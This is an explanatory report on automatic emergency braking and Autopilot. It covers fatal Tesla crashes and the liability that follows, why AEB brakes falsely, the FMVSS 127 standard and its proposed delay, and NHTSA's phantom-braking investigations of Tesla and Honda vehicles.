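Some coverage went further than the findings. The headline on *Runaway Tesla that crashed into a grandmother's living room* (Condon, 2026) stated that a human was steering the car. The NTSB's release establishes who controlled the accelerator, but not whether the steering assistance was still active. The Key Largo crash shows that steering assistance can stay active while the driver controls the accelerator. *Tesla driver accelerated into house in fatal Texas crash, NTSB says* (Shepardson, 2026) stayed closer to the evidence, reporting that the findings support Tesla's argument that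 the driver's action caused the crash.

Even if the driver in the Katy crash pressed the accelerator, that leaves open what the car should have done next. Marquette Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* (2026) compares Katy with the Key Largo crash, in which the car detected the end of the drivable road but failed to react. It treats that failure as a possible precedent for Katy. Investigators would need to establish what the Model 3 in Katy detected, and whether its software could have braked while the pedal was down.

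### What a limit on acceleration would have changed

No pedal-error system described so far would have acted at the speeds of these crashes, and Tesla's own works only at parking speeds.

The Key Largo driver was also pressing too gently to trigger most detectors. A steady press of 20 percent or less looks like an attempt to go a little faster, and apparently it was one. Software that classified it as an error would also reject much of the accelerator use in normal driving.

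The Katy crash is less clear-cut, because the car may have been moving slowly when the press began. If it was rolling through the stop sign at walking pace, it was briefly within the speed range of existing systems. But the house was far away. If the six seconds ran from the start of the press to the impact, and the car accelerated steadily to 73 mph, it covered about 100 meters from a standstill or nearly 140 meters from 30 mph, which is too far for any parking sensor to detect a wall.

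A system like Toyota's special-key function, which can respond without detecting an obstacle, might have intervened if the car was moving slowly enough, unless it classified the pedal press as an ordinary hard start. The table shows what would have happened if such a system had cut the car's acceleration to one-sixth for the whole distance.

| Speed when the press began | Distance to the house | Time to impact, limited (actual: 6 s) | Impact speed, limited (actual: 73 mph) |
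|---|---|---|---|
| Standstill | 98 m | 15 s | 30 mph (48 km/h) |
| 30 mph (48 km/h) | 138 m | 9 s | 40 mph (65 km/h) |

The limited car would have hit the house with between a sixth and a third of the energy. A conscious driver would also have had between three and nine more seconds to notice the mistake and brake. But a car that hits a house at 30 or 40 mph can still kill, and if the driver is unconscious, only automatic braking would prevent the crash.

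A simpler limit would hold the car to a maximum speed whenever driver assistance is on, whatever the driver does with the accelerator. At 30 mph, the Katy car would have had about 17 percent of the energy it had at 73 mph. In Key Largo, Autopilot already had a maximum of 45 mph, which the driver cancelled by pressing the accelerator. If the limit had held, the car would have hit the Tahoe with about half the energy. It would also have taken 15 seconds instead of 11 to cover the last 1,000 feet (about 300 meters), where the driver had a clear view of the junction. He was looking for his phone, so the extra four seconds would have helped only if he had found it in time.

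Braking would have reduced the impact speed much more. The car was about 46 meters from the Tahoe when Autopilot shut itself off, 1.65 seconds before impact. Braking from that point at 5 m/s², the minimum that UN Regulation No. 152 requires, would have cut the impact speed from 62 to about 39 mph (63 km/h). Braking at 8.5 m/s², near the limit on a dry road, would have stopped the car just short. But the car would have had to brake for an object outside its lane while the driver's foot was on the accelerator.

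A fixed maximum would also block drivers who exceed it for good reasons, such as to finish overtaking when a truck is coming the other way. The software could let a kick-down lift the limit. That would have left the limit in place for the Key Largo driver, who was pressing lightly, but removed it for the Katy driver, who had the pedal on the floor. No threshold based only on pedal position would have restrained both drivers and still let the overtaking driver exceed the limit.

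### Liability after an override

*Benavides* was the first trial over a fatal Autopilot crash in which the victim was a third party. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that in the first trial over any fatal Autopilot crash, a driver who had been drinking sued Tesla, and the jury found the company blameless. People outside the car did not choose its software or press its pedals, so a jury has no reason to reduce their compensation for carelessness. It only has to decide how to divide the cost between the driver and the manufacturer.

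The jury found that the driver's press on the accelerator did not break the link between the car's design and the crash. The verdict did not establish that a car must brake against the accelerator, because the jury could have based Tesla's third of the fault on the weak monitoring, the use of Autopilot on an unsuitable road or the warnings. Tesla complains in its request for a new trial that there is no way to tell from the verdict which theory the jurors accepted.

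Tesla and its supporters warn that such verdicts will discourage manufacturers from adding safety features, because a reckless driver can misuse any of them. The argument is strongest for AEB. A company that fits AEB to prevent rear-end crashes should not owe more to the victims of a side impact than a company that fits none. The argument is weaker for Autopilot's steering and cruise control, which are sold largely for convenience and which, according to the plaintiffs, helped cause the driver's inattention. If drivers bore all the liability, manufacturers would also have less reason to improve what happens after an override, for example by sounding a continuous alarm or switching off the steering assistance in stages.

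The victim's family in Katy has sued both Tesla and the driver. Their case is harder than *Benavides* in one way, because a fully pressed accelerator looks much more like a driver taking control than a light press does. It may be easier in another way, because Tesla could argue in *Benavides* that no 2019 car would have stopped at the junction. The Katy car was six model years newer, and Tesla has said that its system can obey traffic signals. If the car's data show that it detected the end of the road while the pedal was down, the family can ask why the system did not act on it.

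## Why automatic emergency braking sometimes brakes for nothing

Automatic emergency braking (AEB) sometimes brakes needlessly because it acts on a prediction. The software estimates where the car and an object ahead will be about a second later, and the car has to brake before it can confirm the estimate. Most false activations begin when the sensors misread an object or the software predicts a path wrongly. Both errors are more likely at higher speeds, because the software has to decide earlier whether to brake. Drivers usually override needless braking by pressing the accelerator.

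### Justified surprises and cruise-control slowdowns

AEB can surprise a driver even when it is right to brake. Suppose the car ahead slows to turn into a driveway, and the driver behind expects it to be out of the way in a second. AEB detects a short gap that is closing fast, and brakes. If the turning car was about to clear the lane, no collision was imminent and this was a false activation. But if the turning car had just stopped halfway for a child on the sidewalk, the same braking prevented a crash. The driver behind may never see the child, and might describe both events the same way.

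Adaptive cruise control can also brake unexpectedly, even without detecting an emergency. It may brake for a truck in the next lane on a bend, or because the software applies an exit ramp's speed-limit sign to the main road. This braking is usually gentler than automatic emergency braking, though it can last longer, and the driver can avoid it by leaving cruise control off. To tell which system braked, an investigator needs to know whether cruise control was on, how hard the car slowed and whether a collision warning sounded, but a driver's complaint may include none of these details.

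### Radar echoes, camera errors and faults

A radar measures how far away an object is by sending out radio waves and timing the echo. The change in the echo's frequency gives the closing speed. Metal reflects these waves strongly, so a steel plate over a roadworks trench or a bridge girder can return an echo much like a car's. The plate and girder are stationary, so the car closes on them at its own speed, as it would on a stopped car.

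Radar can mistake a bridge over the road for a stopped car because many automotive radars measure height poorly. If the underside of a bridge is 5 meters above the road and the radar is half a meter above it, the bridge is only 2.6 degrees above the horizontal from 100 meters away and about 9 degrees from 28 meters. When the car is climbing toward a crest with a bridge just beyond it, the bridge may be straight ahead of the radar. Designers can make the software ignore echoes from stationary objects, but the car may then fail to brake for stopped traffic.

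A camera can usually tell a bridge from a truck, but the software that classifies its images relies on patterns of shape and shade. It can mistake a dark shadow across the lane for an obstacle, or a life-size picture of a person on the back of a bus for a pedestrian. A single camera also has to estimate distance indirectly, often from where the object meets the road in the image. A one-pixel error in locating that point causes four times as much error in the distance estimate when the object is twice as far away.

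Cars with both sensors can wait until the two agree before braking hard. This filters out many errors, but the car may then fail to brake hard for a pedestrian at night whom only the radar has detected. Agreement also takes time, and Bosch told NHTSA that in tests at about 75 km/h (47 mph), it had difficulty consistently combining the sensors' readings soon enough to avoid the obstacle.

Damage can cause false activations in a car that used to brake correctly. NHTSA warned that a misaligned sensor or frayed wiring could give the software incomplete information and lead to a dangerous maneuver. A sensor that points one degree to the side misplaces an object 28 meters away by half a meter, and one 100 meters away by 1.7 meters. Even a fairly slow collision can misalign a sensor, and replacing the windshield can misalign the camera behind it.

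Software can also fail when every sensor is working properly. For example, it might match a radar echo from a bridge with the camera's image of a car in the next lane, and so falsely detect a stationary car ahead. Every car with that software has the same fault, which may recur at the same spot. MEMA, a US association of parts suppliers, told NHTSA that certain objects and structures predictably trigger AEB by mistake, and that many drivers can currently switch it off in such cases.

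### Wrong predictions about where the car is going

Automatic emergency braking can brake unnecessarily even when it identifies an object correctly, because it also has to predict whether the car will hit that object. Honda described a road that bends left with a car parked on the right. Just before the bend, the parked car is straight ahead, although the driver is about to steer past it.

Software commonly predicts a car's path from its speed and how quickly it is turning. Until the driver turns the wheel, this method predicts a straight line. On a bend of radius *R*, a straight line is off by about *d*²/(2*R*) after a distance *d*. If the radius is 200 meters, the error is 2 meters at a distance of 28 meters, which is more than the width of most cars. At 14 meters, the error is half a meter.

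NHTSA replied that software can work out the shape of the road, and that the system receives more data as the car approaches. Lane markings help where the camera can see them. But the point about more data partly supports Honda, because the car can use that data only if it has time to wait.

Predicting what other people will do is harder still. A car traveling at 60 km/h (37 mph) needs to start braking nearly a second before it would reach someone crossing the road. In that time, a person walking at 5 km/h covers about 1.3 meters. Someone about to step in front of the car may therefore still be on the sidewalk when the car would have to start braking, along with many others who will stop at the curb.

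### Why a fast car must brake before the driver must steer

A car that brakes at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*a*) to stop. Dividing that distance by *v* gives the time to collision at which it must start braking for a stationary object:

*t* (brake) = *v*/(2*a*)

The driver might avoid the same object by swerving. Moving sideways by a distance *w* at a constant sideways acceleration *s* takes

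*t* (swerve) = √(2*w*/*s*)

The braking time grows in proportion to speed, but the swerving time doesn't depend on speed. A swerve of 2 meters with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² takes 0.89 seconds. With hard braking of 8.8 m/s², the two times are equal at about 57 km/h (35 mph). Above that speed, a car has to start braking while the driver could still steer around the object in order to stop before hitting it.

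| Speed | Latest time to start braking | Distance from the object | Time the driver still has to begin a swerve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h (25 mph) | 0.63 s | 7 m | None; the last chance was 0.26 s earlier |
| 60 km/h (37 mph) | 0.95 s | 16 m | 0.05 s |
| 80 km/h (50 mph) | 1.26 s | 28 m | 0.37 s |
| 100 km/h (62 mph) | 1.58 s | 44 m | 0.68 s |

At 40 km/h, AEB can wait until braking is the only way left to avoid a collision, so a collision would be almost certain if it didn't brake. At 80 km/h, it has to brake 0.37 seconds before that point. Some drivers who are that close to an object are distracted and will hit it, but others are about to change lanes.

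The sensors' evidence is also weaker at the earlier moment. On the bend with a 200-meter radius, the straight-line prediction is off by 2 meters when the car must brake, but by only 1 meter at the driver's last chance to swerve. If the car waited until then to brake, it would hit a real obstacle at about 43 km/h (27 mph).

These figures assume a dry, level road and that both braking and swerving reach full strength instantly. Real brakes need a few tenths of a second to build pressure, so the car has to act sooner than the table shows. Steering takes time too. The calculation also assumes empty space beside the obstacle and a driver who swerves hard. A driver who manages only 3 m/s² needs 1.15 seconds, so the speed at which the two times are equal rises to about 73 km/h. If the driver swerves hard and the car has to move only 1 meter sideways, that speed falls to about 40 km/h.

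When the vehicle ahead is moving steadily, *v* is the closing speed. A car doing 100 km/h behind a truck doing 60 km/h can wait to brake until 0.63 seconds before impact. The conflict with steering is therefore worst for stationary objects, which radar also most easily confuses with plates and bridges.

### What FMVSS 127 requires

This problem hardly arose in earlier US tests. The manufacturers' voluntary commitment and NHTSA's consumer ratings only involved testing AEB at up to 40 km/h when the vehicle ahead was stopped. FMVSS 127 raises that limit to 80 km/h, without any braking by the driver. At twice the speed, the car must start braking at twice the time to collision and four times the distance.

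In these track tests, as in the 2023 proposal, the car must not touch the target. Other tests, at up to 100 km/h, use a slower or braking vehicle as the target. In some of these tests, a robot presses the brake too weakly and AEB must add the remaining braking. The pedestrian tests run at up to 65 km/h (40 mph), some of them in the dark.

Outside the track tests, the final rule added upper limits to the speeds at which AEB must operate: 145 km/h (90 mph) for vehicles and 73 km/h (45 mph) for pedestrians. Below these limits the car must brake, but it doesn't have to avoid every collision.

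NHTSA runs two tests for false activation. In one, the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate of the kind that covers roadworks, 2.4 meters wide, 3.7 meters long and 25 millimeters thick. In the other, the pass-through test, it drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars whose nearest front wheels are 4.5 meters apart. NHTSA runs each test with and without the driver's brake applied. AEB must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any braking by the driver.

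The limit still allows noticeable braking. A car that slowed at just under 0.25 g for two seconds would drop from 80 to about 62 km/h and stay within the limit. That is much milder than a full emergency stop, but it could surprise a driver close behind.

The tests also cover few of the known causes. The plate test mainly tests the radar, and the pass-through test checks whether the car ignores vehicles beside its path on a straight road. Neither includes a bridge, a shadow, a pedestrian waiting at the curb or Honda's parked car on a bend. A car could pass both tests and still often brake needlessly in those situations.

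The standard also doesn't set an earliest moment for braking. Manufacturers asked for a definition of "imminent", which would have helped distinguish early braking from false activation. The agency declined in November 2024, saying the word had its plain meaning (Federal Register, 2024). It removed the word from the vehicle performance test to make clear that the test has no requirement for when AEB activates.

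NHTSA considered two alternatives to the false-activation tests and adopted neither. One would have required manufacturers to document that they followed a recognized safety process in developing the system. Such a process can cover far more situations than two track tests, but documentation is evidence of careful engineering and doesn't measure how often the car brakes for nothing. The rule would also be hard to reconcile with US law, under which safety standards must use objective terms.

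The other alternative was to make cars store data about AEB activations. This would have provided direct evidence from real roads, including activations that caused no crash. Crash recorders miss most of these because they usually save data only after an impact or something close to one. Stored data would not have prevented the first false activations, but investigators could have used it to find a pattern before many people were hurt. A standard could also require both tests and stored data.

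### The manufacturers' objections

Carmakers argued that the no-contact requirement would force AEB to brake before it had enough evidence. Honda said current systems would have to intervene when recognition was much less reliable, and would need a complete redesign. Several companies preferred the approach in UN Regulation No. 152, which permits some low-speed contact.

NHTSA answered that it did not expect false activations from well-designed systems and would not lower the standard to match poor performers. It left the choice of sensors and software to manufacturers, who remain responsible for safety defects, including false activation. The agency also promised to keep monitoring complaints.

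NHTSA's evidence that the requirement was achievable came from track tests. In 2020, none of the eleven vehicles tested passed every test, although three avoided a stopped car at speeds up to 72 km/h (45 mph). In 2023, NHTSA tested six newer models from different manufacturers. In the tests with a vehicle ahead, one model avoided contact at least once in every condition, but in only two of five runs in the hardest condition.

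The results for pedestrians were similarly mixed. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, told NHTSA that 33 of 194 systems in 2023 models avoided the dummy in every daytime test, and 12 of 114 did so in every nighttime test.

These results show that some cars could already come close to the standard five or six years before the deadline, but they provide little evidence of how often the same cars brake needlessly. A car could avoid every target on a test track by braking very early for anything in front of it, and only the plate and pass-through tests would penalize it. NHTSA is right that better sensors can reduce both kinds of error, but manufacturers can also meet the standard by accepting more false activations.

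#### Braking early and steering away

Honda, Nissan and others objected that early braking ignores the driver's chance to steer away. NHTSA replied that swerving works only if an adjacent lane has enough room and the driver can control the car at speed. NHTSA would also expect a driver to brake first. The standard doesn't specify what automatic emergency braking must do once the driver steers.

Manufacturers can therefore make AEB release the brakes when the driver turns the wheel sharply. This helps a driver who has already started to swerve more than one who was about to, because tires braking at their limit have little grip left for turning until the brakes release. Still, NHTSA has the better argument when the obstacle is real, since most drivers who get that close without reacting are in danger of crashing. Its argument is weaker when the car has predicted the path incorrectly and there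 was nothing to avoid.

#### Permitting a slow impact

Manufacturers also asked NHTSA to permit a slow impact. Mitsubishi argued that hitting another car at 10 km/h (6 mph) is about as safe as missing it, and the carmakers' association later petitioned for that limit. NHTSA refused. The calculation above suggests that the change would have made little difference to the timing, because a car travelling at 80 km/h could start braking only 0.02 seconds later if it were allowed to hit the obstacle at 10 km/h instead of having to stop.

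The same figure shows that the requirement leaves little room for error. A car that starts braking 0.02 seconds, or 44 centimeters, too late hits the target at 10 km/h and fails. To be sure of passing, a manufacturer will probably make the car brake earlier than necessary. With a margin of 0.2 seconds, the car starts braking 32.5 meters from the obstacle instead of 28, and the prediction error on the 200-meter bend grows from 2.0 to 2.6 meters. FCA, which makes Chrysler and Jeep vehicles, raised the issue of margins, and NHTSA replied that each company can choose its own.

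Petitioners suggested letting a car pass if it succeeded in, say, five out of seven runs. NHTSA refused this too, according to the Federal Register. This would probably have reduced the incentive to brake early more than a 10 km/h allowance would, because a car could occasionally brake late and still pass. But cars that sometimes hit the target in ideal conditions would also have passed.

Larger concessions would have let AEB brake later. MEMA proposed requiring full avoidance only up to about 40 km/h, where AEB can wait until the driver can no longer swerve. For pedestrians, the carmakers' association proposed full avoidance up to 30 km/h (19 mph) and, at higher speeds, an impact at no more than 25 km/h (16 mph). It said this would keep the risk of serious injury well below 10 percent and reduce false positives. Under this proposal, a car traveling at 60 km/h could start braking about 0.16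 seconds later, in which time a pedestrian walks about 23 centimeters.

That makes the system slightly more certain but considerably increases the harm to the pedestrian. NHTSA rejected the idea on principle, saying that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed.

#### Switching AEB off

The standard bans a switch whose only purpose is to turn AEB off. Carmakers and dealers wanted one, partly because of false activations. The dealers' association cited a Consumer Reports survey in which only 59 percent of respondents were satisfied with their AEB. NHTSA accepted that false activations cause complaints but said that switching the system off would not solve an engineering problem.

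Police vehicles are an exception and may have a switch to turn AEB off, because officers sometimes ram a suspect's car or drive in tight formation. A car may also disable AEB automatically when it is towing a trailer, since hard braking could make the trailer swing round, or when a snowplow blocks the sensors. A warning light must then stay on.

An ordinary driver whose car brakes at the same bridge every morning would have no switch to turn AEB off. NHTSA's concern is reasonable, because a driver who turns AEB off because of one bridge also loses its protection everywhere else. But without a switch, the driver depends more on being able to cancel the braking with the accelerator, which FMVSS 127 doesn't guarantee either.

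After NHTSA rejected most of the petitions, the carmakers' association, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2025), asked a federal appeals court in January 2025 to review the rule.

### The proposal to delay the rule until 2031

NHTSA has proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking (AEB) mandate by two years, but the title of its November 24, 2026 press release, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, makes the delay sound final. Large manufacturers would have until September 1, 2031, instead of 2029, and small ones until September 1, 2032. The proposal would also clarify how far test speeds may vary and add a procedure for checking that AEB can detect its own malfunctions.

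The proposal would leave the main performance requirements in place. *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026) lists operating speeds of up to 90 mph for vehicles and 45 mph for pedestrians among the agency's clarifications, but both were already in the 2024 rule.

NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". According to NHTSA, preliminary tests of 2025 models show that AEB still does not consistently avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency says more time would let manufacturers fix these problems before they must install AEB in every car.

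The 2025 models are weak evidence of what manufacturers could achieve by 2029. Many went on sale in 2024, the year NHTSA issued the rule, so their engineers had little chance to design for it. That year, NHTSA said test results were uneven because manufacturers design systems to meet whatever thresholds exist. By that reasoning, the lack of progress mainly shows that the new threshold had not yet taken effect.

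The case for a delay would be stronger if NHTSA could show that manufacturers had tried to meet the standard and found that false activations rose. The agency is now asking for comments and performance data on whether the requirements are practicable, how often AEB brakes falsely and how dangerous unexpected braking is. The public has 60 days to respond after the proposal appears in the Federal Register.

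To be useful, the data would need to show how often each version of the software brakes per million kilometers, how much speed the car loses, and whether anything was in its path. It should also cover prototypes that meet the no-contact requirement, since data from today's cars can't show how the standard would affect the false-activation rate. Manufacturers hold most of this information and have an interest in a weaker rule, so they may submit only what supports one. If the 2024 standard had required cars to store AEB data, NHTSA would eventually have had a source that didn't depend on manufacturers' cooperation.

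Safety groups oppose the delay. In Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026), the coalition's president, Cathy Chase, calls the delay unnecessary and notes that the original deadline gave manufacturers more than five years. She argues that the industry should be able to comply by 2029 because about 90 percent of new cars already have some form of AEB. The National Consumers League (2026) also objected.

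However, fitting vehicles with AEB is much easier than meeting FMVSS 127. In December, IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reported that all 20 manufacturers had fulfilled their voluntary pledge for vehicles up to 10,000 pounds (4,536 kg). That pledge covers low-speed braking, so the report is consistent with NHTSA's finding that current systems perform poorly at high speed.

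Chase's better argument is that waiting does harm. Every car sold under the old rules may stay on the road for a decade or more, and NHTSA expected the standard to save hundreds of lives a year. If false activations are the real concern, the agency could keep the 2029 deadline for low speeds, where AEB can wait to brake until a crash is nearly certain, and delay only the high-speed tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety also want NHTSA to leave the requirements themselves intact, regardless of the comments.

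## What investigations and recalls show about unwanted braking

When a car brakes hard for no visible reason, there is usually no public record unless the driver complains. In the United States, drivers can complain to NHTSA, which investigates possible safety defects and can order a recall if it finds one. Its investigations of Tesla and Honda cover nearly 4 million vehicles, but most of the incidents in them are unverified reports from drivers.

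### From complaint to recall

Manufacturers must also send NHTSA regular reports on injuries, claims and problems in the field. If investigators see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation and ask the manufacturer for its records. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), which opened the case on the Honda Insight and Passport, cites owners' complaints and manufacturer field reports as the reasons.

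The agency then either closes the case or upgrades it to an engineering analysis. TFLcar's *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem* describes this second stage as more hands-on. NHTSA must take this step before it can demand a recall, according to Carrier Management (2024). Manufacturers can recall cars voluntarily at any time, and most recalls happen that way. In a recall, the company must notify owners and fix the defect for free, possibly with a software download.

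The table compares three investigations with a 2021 Tesla recall. The investigation figures come mainly from NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), which closed the Tesla case, and from the documents that opened the two Honda engineering analyses in April 2024 and January 2025.

| | Tesla recall, 2021 | Tesla Model 3 and Model Y | Honda Accord and CR-V | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
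| What braked | AEB | Cruise control | AEB | AEB |
| Vehicles | 11,704 | 695,000 | Nearly 3 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | No count | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Reports from the manufacturer | No count | 25,731 | Withheld | 412 |
| Alleged crashes | None known | None | 47 | 3 |
| Alleged injuries | None known | None | 93 incidents | 3 incidents, 8 people |
| Cause | Two chips stopped communicating after an update | Not established | Not established by NHTSA; Honda cited software in 2026 | Not established |
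| Remedy | Software update | Software updates in 2022, without a recall | Software update for some model years, without a recall | No recall found |
| Status in December 2026 | Completed | Closed June 29, 2026 | No closure found | No closure found |

### Recalls with an identified cause

In October 2021, Tesla sent some owners a new test version of its Full Self-Driving software. Drivers soon reported false collision warnings and sudden braking. Tesla traced the problem to a communication failure between two chips, which could make the software misjudge the speed of other vehicles. The company sent out a corrected version within days and recalled the affected cars.

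This fault was unusually easy to find. It first appeared right after the update, so engineers could compare the new version with the old one.

Other manufacturers have identified specific triggers. In 2015, Toyota recalled about 31,000 Avalon and Lexus ES sedans because their AEB could mistake a steel joint or plate in the road for an obstacle. That year Ford recalled about 37,000 F-150 pickups whose cruise control radar could place a large, reflective truck in the wrong lane while the pickup was passing it. Mazda recalled about 35,000 Mazda3 cars in 2019 because incorrectly programmed AEB software could detect obstacles that weren't there.

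Recalls probably overrepresent faults with a repeatable trigger, such as driving over a steel plate or past a shiny truck, because engineers can reproduce them in tests. A car that brakes unexpectedly twice a year under a particular mix of sun and shadow may be just as dangerous, but its owner will have trouble proving the fault.

### Why NHTSA closed the Tesla investigation

NHTSA opened its investigation of 2021 and 2022 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars in February 2022. Drivers said their cars had slowed suddenly on fast roads with nothing ahead in their lane, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. This happened only when cruise control, Autopilot or Full Self-Driving was on. NHTSA distinguished this slowing from automatic emergency braking (AEB), which in these cars runs all the time and sounds a warning when it brakes.

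Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reported on July 2 that NHTSA had closed the investigation, mainly because of the "low demonstrated hazard to drivers". After removing duplicates, NHTSA had about 25,900 reports and had identified no collisions. The cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely, and the agency judged that the gap to the vehicle behind had not shrunk enough to cause a crash.

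Drivers typically reported that the unwanted braking cut their speed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) in one to three seconds. A loss of 15 mph in two seconds is about 0.34 g, more than the 0.25 g that FMVSS 127 permits in its false-activation tests for AEB.

Whether such a slowdown causes a crash depends largely on the driver behind. If that driver brakes just as hard and down to the same speed, but starts later, the gap between the cars shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. If the Tesla loses 15 mph (6.7 meters per second) and the delay is 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 10 meters. At 70 mph (113 km/h), a driver following two seconds behind is 63 meters back and one following half a second behind is 16 meters back, so both avoid a collision. But if the closer driver takes three seconds to react, the gap shrinks by 20 meters and the cars collide.

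The lack of crashes among the 25,900 reports is strong evidence that unwanted braking rarely causes them. If the reports were a random sample of these events, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 8,600 ends in a collision. They aren't a random sample, but they are unlikely to leave out crashes, because a driver who had been hit from behind would have had more reason to complain than one who was only frightened.

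NHTSA also cited the decline in reports, from 45 incidents in 2024 to 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to reduce unexpected deceleration. The agency had received about 32 complaints a week in the first seven weeks of that year. Judging from the totals, it received roughly 800 more between the opening of the case and the end of 2023, or about eight a week.

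A successful update could explain that pattern, but so could fading publicity, or owners who had come to expect the problem and stopped reporting it. Hundreds of complaints arrived after the updates, although some may have described earlier incidents. NHTSA's closing document doesn't give the rates of unwanted braking per kilometer before and after each update, which could show whether the updates worked.

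It also does not establish a cause. The agency found that some of Tesla's data matched the company's switch in mid-2021 from a combination of radar and cameras to cameras alone. The complaints about shadows also suggest the switch played a part, since shadows can trigger false detections in a camera but not in radar.

Drivers typically ended unwanted braking by cruise control by pressing the accelerator, which supports letting the accelerator cancel it. The evidence is weaker for automatic emergency braking (AEB), which brakes harder and gives the driver less time to respond.

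NHTSA stated that closing the investigation did not rule out a safety defect, and it can reopen the matter. The decision seems to reflect a judgment about harm, since the cars did slow down unexpectedly but apparently without causing crashes.

### The Honda Accord and CR-V

The Honda complaints concern the company's AEB, called the Collision Mitigation Braking System, and include reports of crashes. NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation in February 2022 covering 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs and 2018 to 2019 Accords, about 1.7 million vehicles. When the agency upgraded the case in April 2024, it added model years 2020 to 2022, bringing the total to nearly 3 million.

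News reports gave different figures because NHTSA counts in several ways. It had received 1,294 complaints directly from consumers, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Adding Honda's records and removing duplicates gave 47 crashes and 93 incidents with an injury. The Associated Press story *US probe of Hondas that can activate emergency braking for no reason* (Click2Houston, 2024) gave 112 injuries, probably the number of people hurt in those 93 incidents.

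Carrier Management reported 2,876 consumer complaints, more than twice NHTSA's figure. The higher number is probably the total from all sources. If so, Honda knew of at least 1,582 cases that had not reached the agency directly. Honda's own count is not public, and CarComplaints' *Forward Collision Avoidance*, a copy of NHTSA's summary, shows it only as "X, XXX".

There were about twice as many injury incidents as crashes, so about half or more of them happened without a reported collision. A sudden stop can throw an occupant against the seat belt hard enough to hurt, even without a collision.

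Some Honda drivers also describe losing much more speed than the typical Tesla complaint does. In *NHTSA ODI #11687758* (vindecoder.site, 2025), the owner of a 2020 Accord says the car slowed from 65 to 25 mph (105 to 40 km/h) on an interstate. A driver following one second behind at 65 mph has a gap of 29 meters and, by the earlier calculation, would lose 27 of them if they took 1.5 seconds to react. The owner was unsure which system had braked, and one complaint cannot represent 1,294, but braking on that scale could explain why the Honda files contain crashes and the Tesla files don't.

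#### What NHTSA asked Honda

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA24002-01* (2024), a letter sent to Honda that July, shows what an engineering analysis involves. By then the agency had 1,397 reports. It asked Honda for the location of each incident, the speed limit and nearby features such as an overpass or a construction plate. It also asked for the car's stored braking event closest to the incident, including its duration, the starting and ending speeds, the strongest braking commanded and the system that commanded it.

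The agency also asked Honda for its requirements on false positives and for every driver action that cancels the braking, including the minimum pedal movement and duration. It asked whether a driver must fully release the accelerator before pressing it can cancel AEB. That could matter a great deal on a highway, where a driver who isn't using cruise control already has a foot on the pedal. If lifting off and pressing again took half a second, a car braking at 8 m/s² would lose another 14 km/h (9 mph).

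Honda faced penalties of $27,168 per violation per day at most, up to a total of about $136 million, if it did not answer fully. Its replies could fill many of the gaps in the complaint data, but companies can ask NHTSA to keep such information confidential.

#### The 2026 software update

On July 24, 2026, Honda told dealers to update the software in 2018 to 2020 Accords and most 2017 to 2019 CR-Vs. American Honda's *Product Update* (Blank, 2026) attributed the campaign to "software programming issues" that could cause unexpected deceleration. Honda expected to start notifying owners in late August (Blank, 2026).

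A week later American Honda replaced the bulletin. The new version no longer mentioned programming issues, and said the software would "enhance driver experience" by changing when and how much the car slows down. It also made clear that the update covered cruise control and a system that brakes when the car leaves the road, as well as AEB. Both bulletins list the same software version numbers, so Honda seems to have changed its explanation but not the repair.

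The update is not a recall, and neither bulletin mentions NHTSA's investigation. The update leaves out the 2021 and 2022 Accords and the 2020 to 2022 CR-Vs, which the investigation covers. Those cars may have different software or a different problem, but Honda has not offered their owners this remedy.

As of early December 2026, there was no sign that NHTSA had closed the case or that Honda had recalled the cars. If the update works, complaints about the updated cars should fall faster than complaints about the model years it leaves out. That comparison would be more convincing than a fall in total complaints, because publicity affects both groups.

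### The Honda Insight and Passport

NHTSA opened a similar investigation in March 2024 into the Honda Insight and Passport. It upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis on January 17, 2025, and added the 2023 Passport. According to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025), Honda knew of 412 reports that might relate to unwanted braking, and the agency had received 106 complaints.

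Three reports alleged a crash. The document's injury figures conflict. Its table lists three incidents with eight people injured, while its text refers to two reports that alleged an injury. With so few crashes, a single one involving several passengers can change how severe the whole case appears.

As with the Accord and CR-V, there was no sign of a recall or closure by early December 2026. The July software update does not cover either model.

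### Honda's reply that owners misunderstood

Honda gave NHTSA much the same answer in both investigations, that some customers possibly had an "inadequate understanding" of AEB and its limitations. Some probably did, since drivers can mistake justified braking or a cruise-control slowdown for a false activation.

Many owners told NHTSA that dealers could not reproduce the problem or had called the braking normal. A dealer who cannot reproduce the braking cannot tell whether the owner misunderstood it. Braking can also be normal for a design that is unsafe, since an owner who understands why the car brakes still risks being hit from behind.

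Owners of Honda CR-Vs and Accords sued the company over phantom braking. Honda argued in court that its manuals clearly explain the system's limitations, and the jury found in its favor, according to Carscoops' *CR-V And Accord Owners Lose Eight-Year Phantom Braking Case Against Honda*. Honda said afterwards that the allegations about the system "did not reflect the common real-world performance".

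Unwanted braking may well be uncommon, but it can still cause crashes across 3 million cars. Miami Herald's *Honda Wins 8-Year Phantom Braking Lawsuit Covering CR-V and Accord* says the jury exonerated Honda, which overstates the verdict if it means the cars have no defect. The jury decided the owners' legal claims, while NHTSA has to decide whether the braking poses an unreasonable risk to safety.

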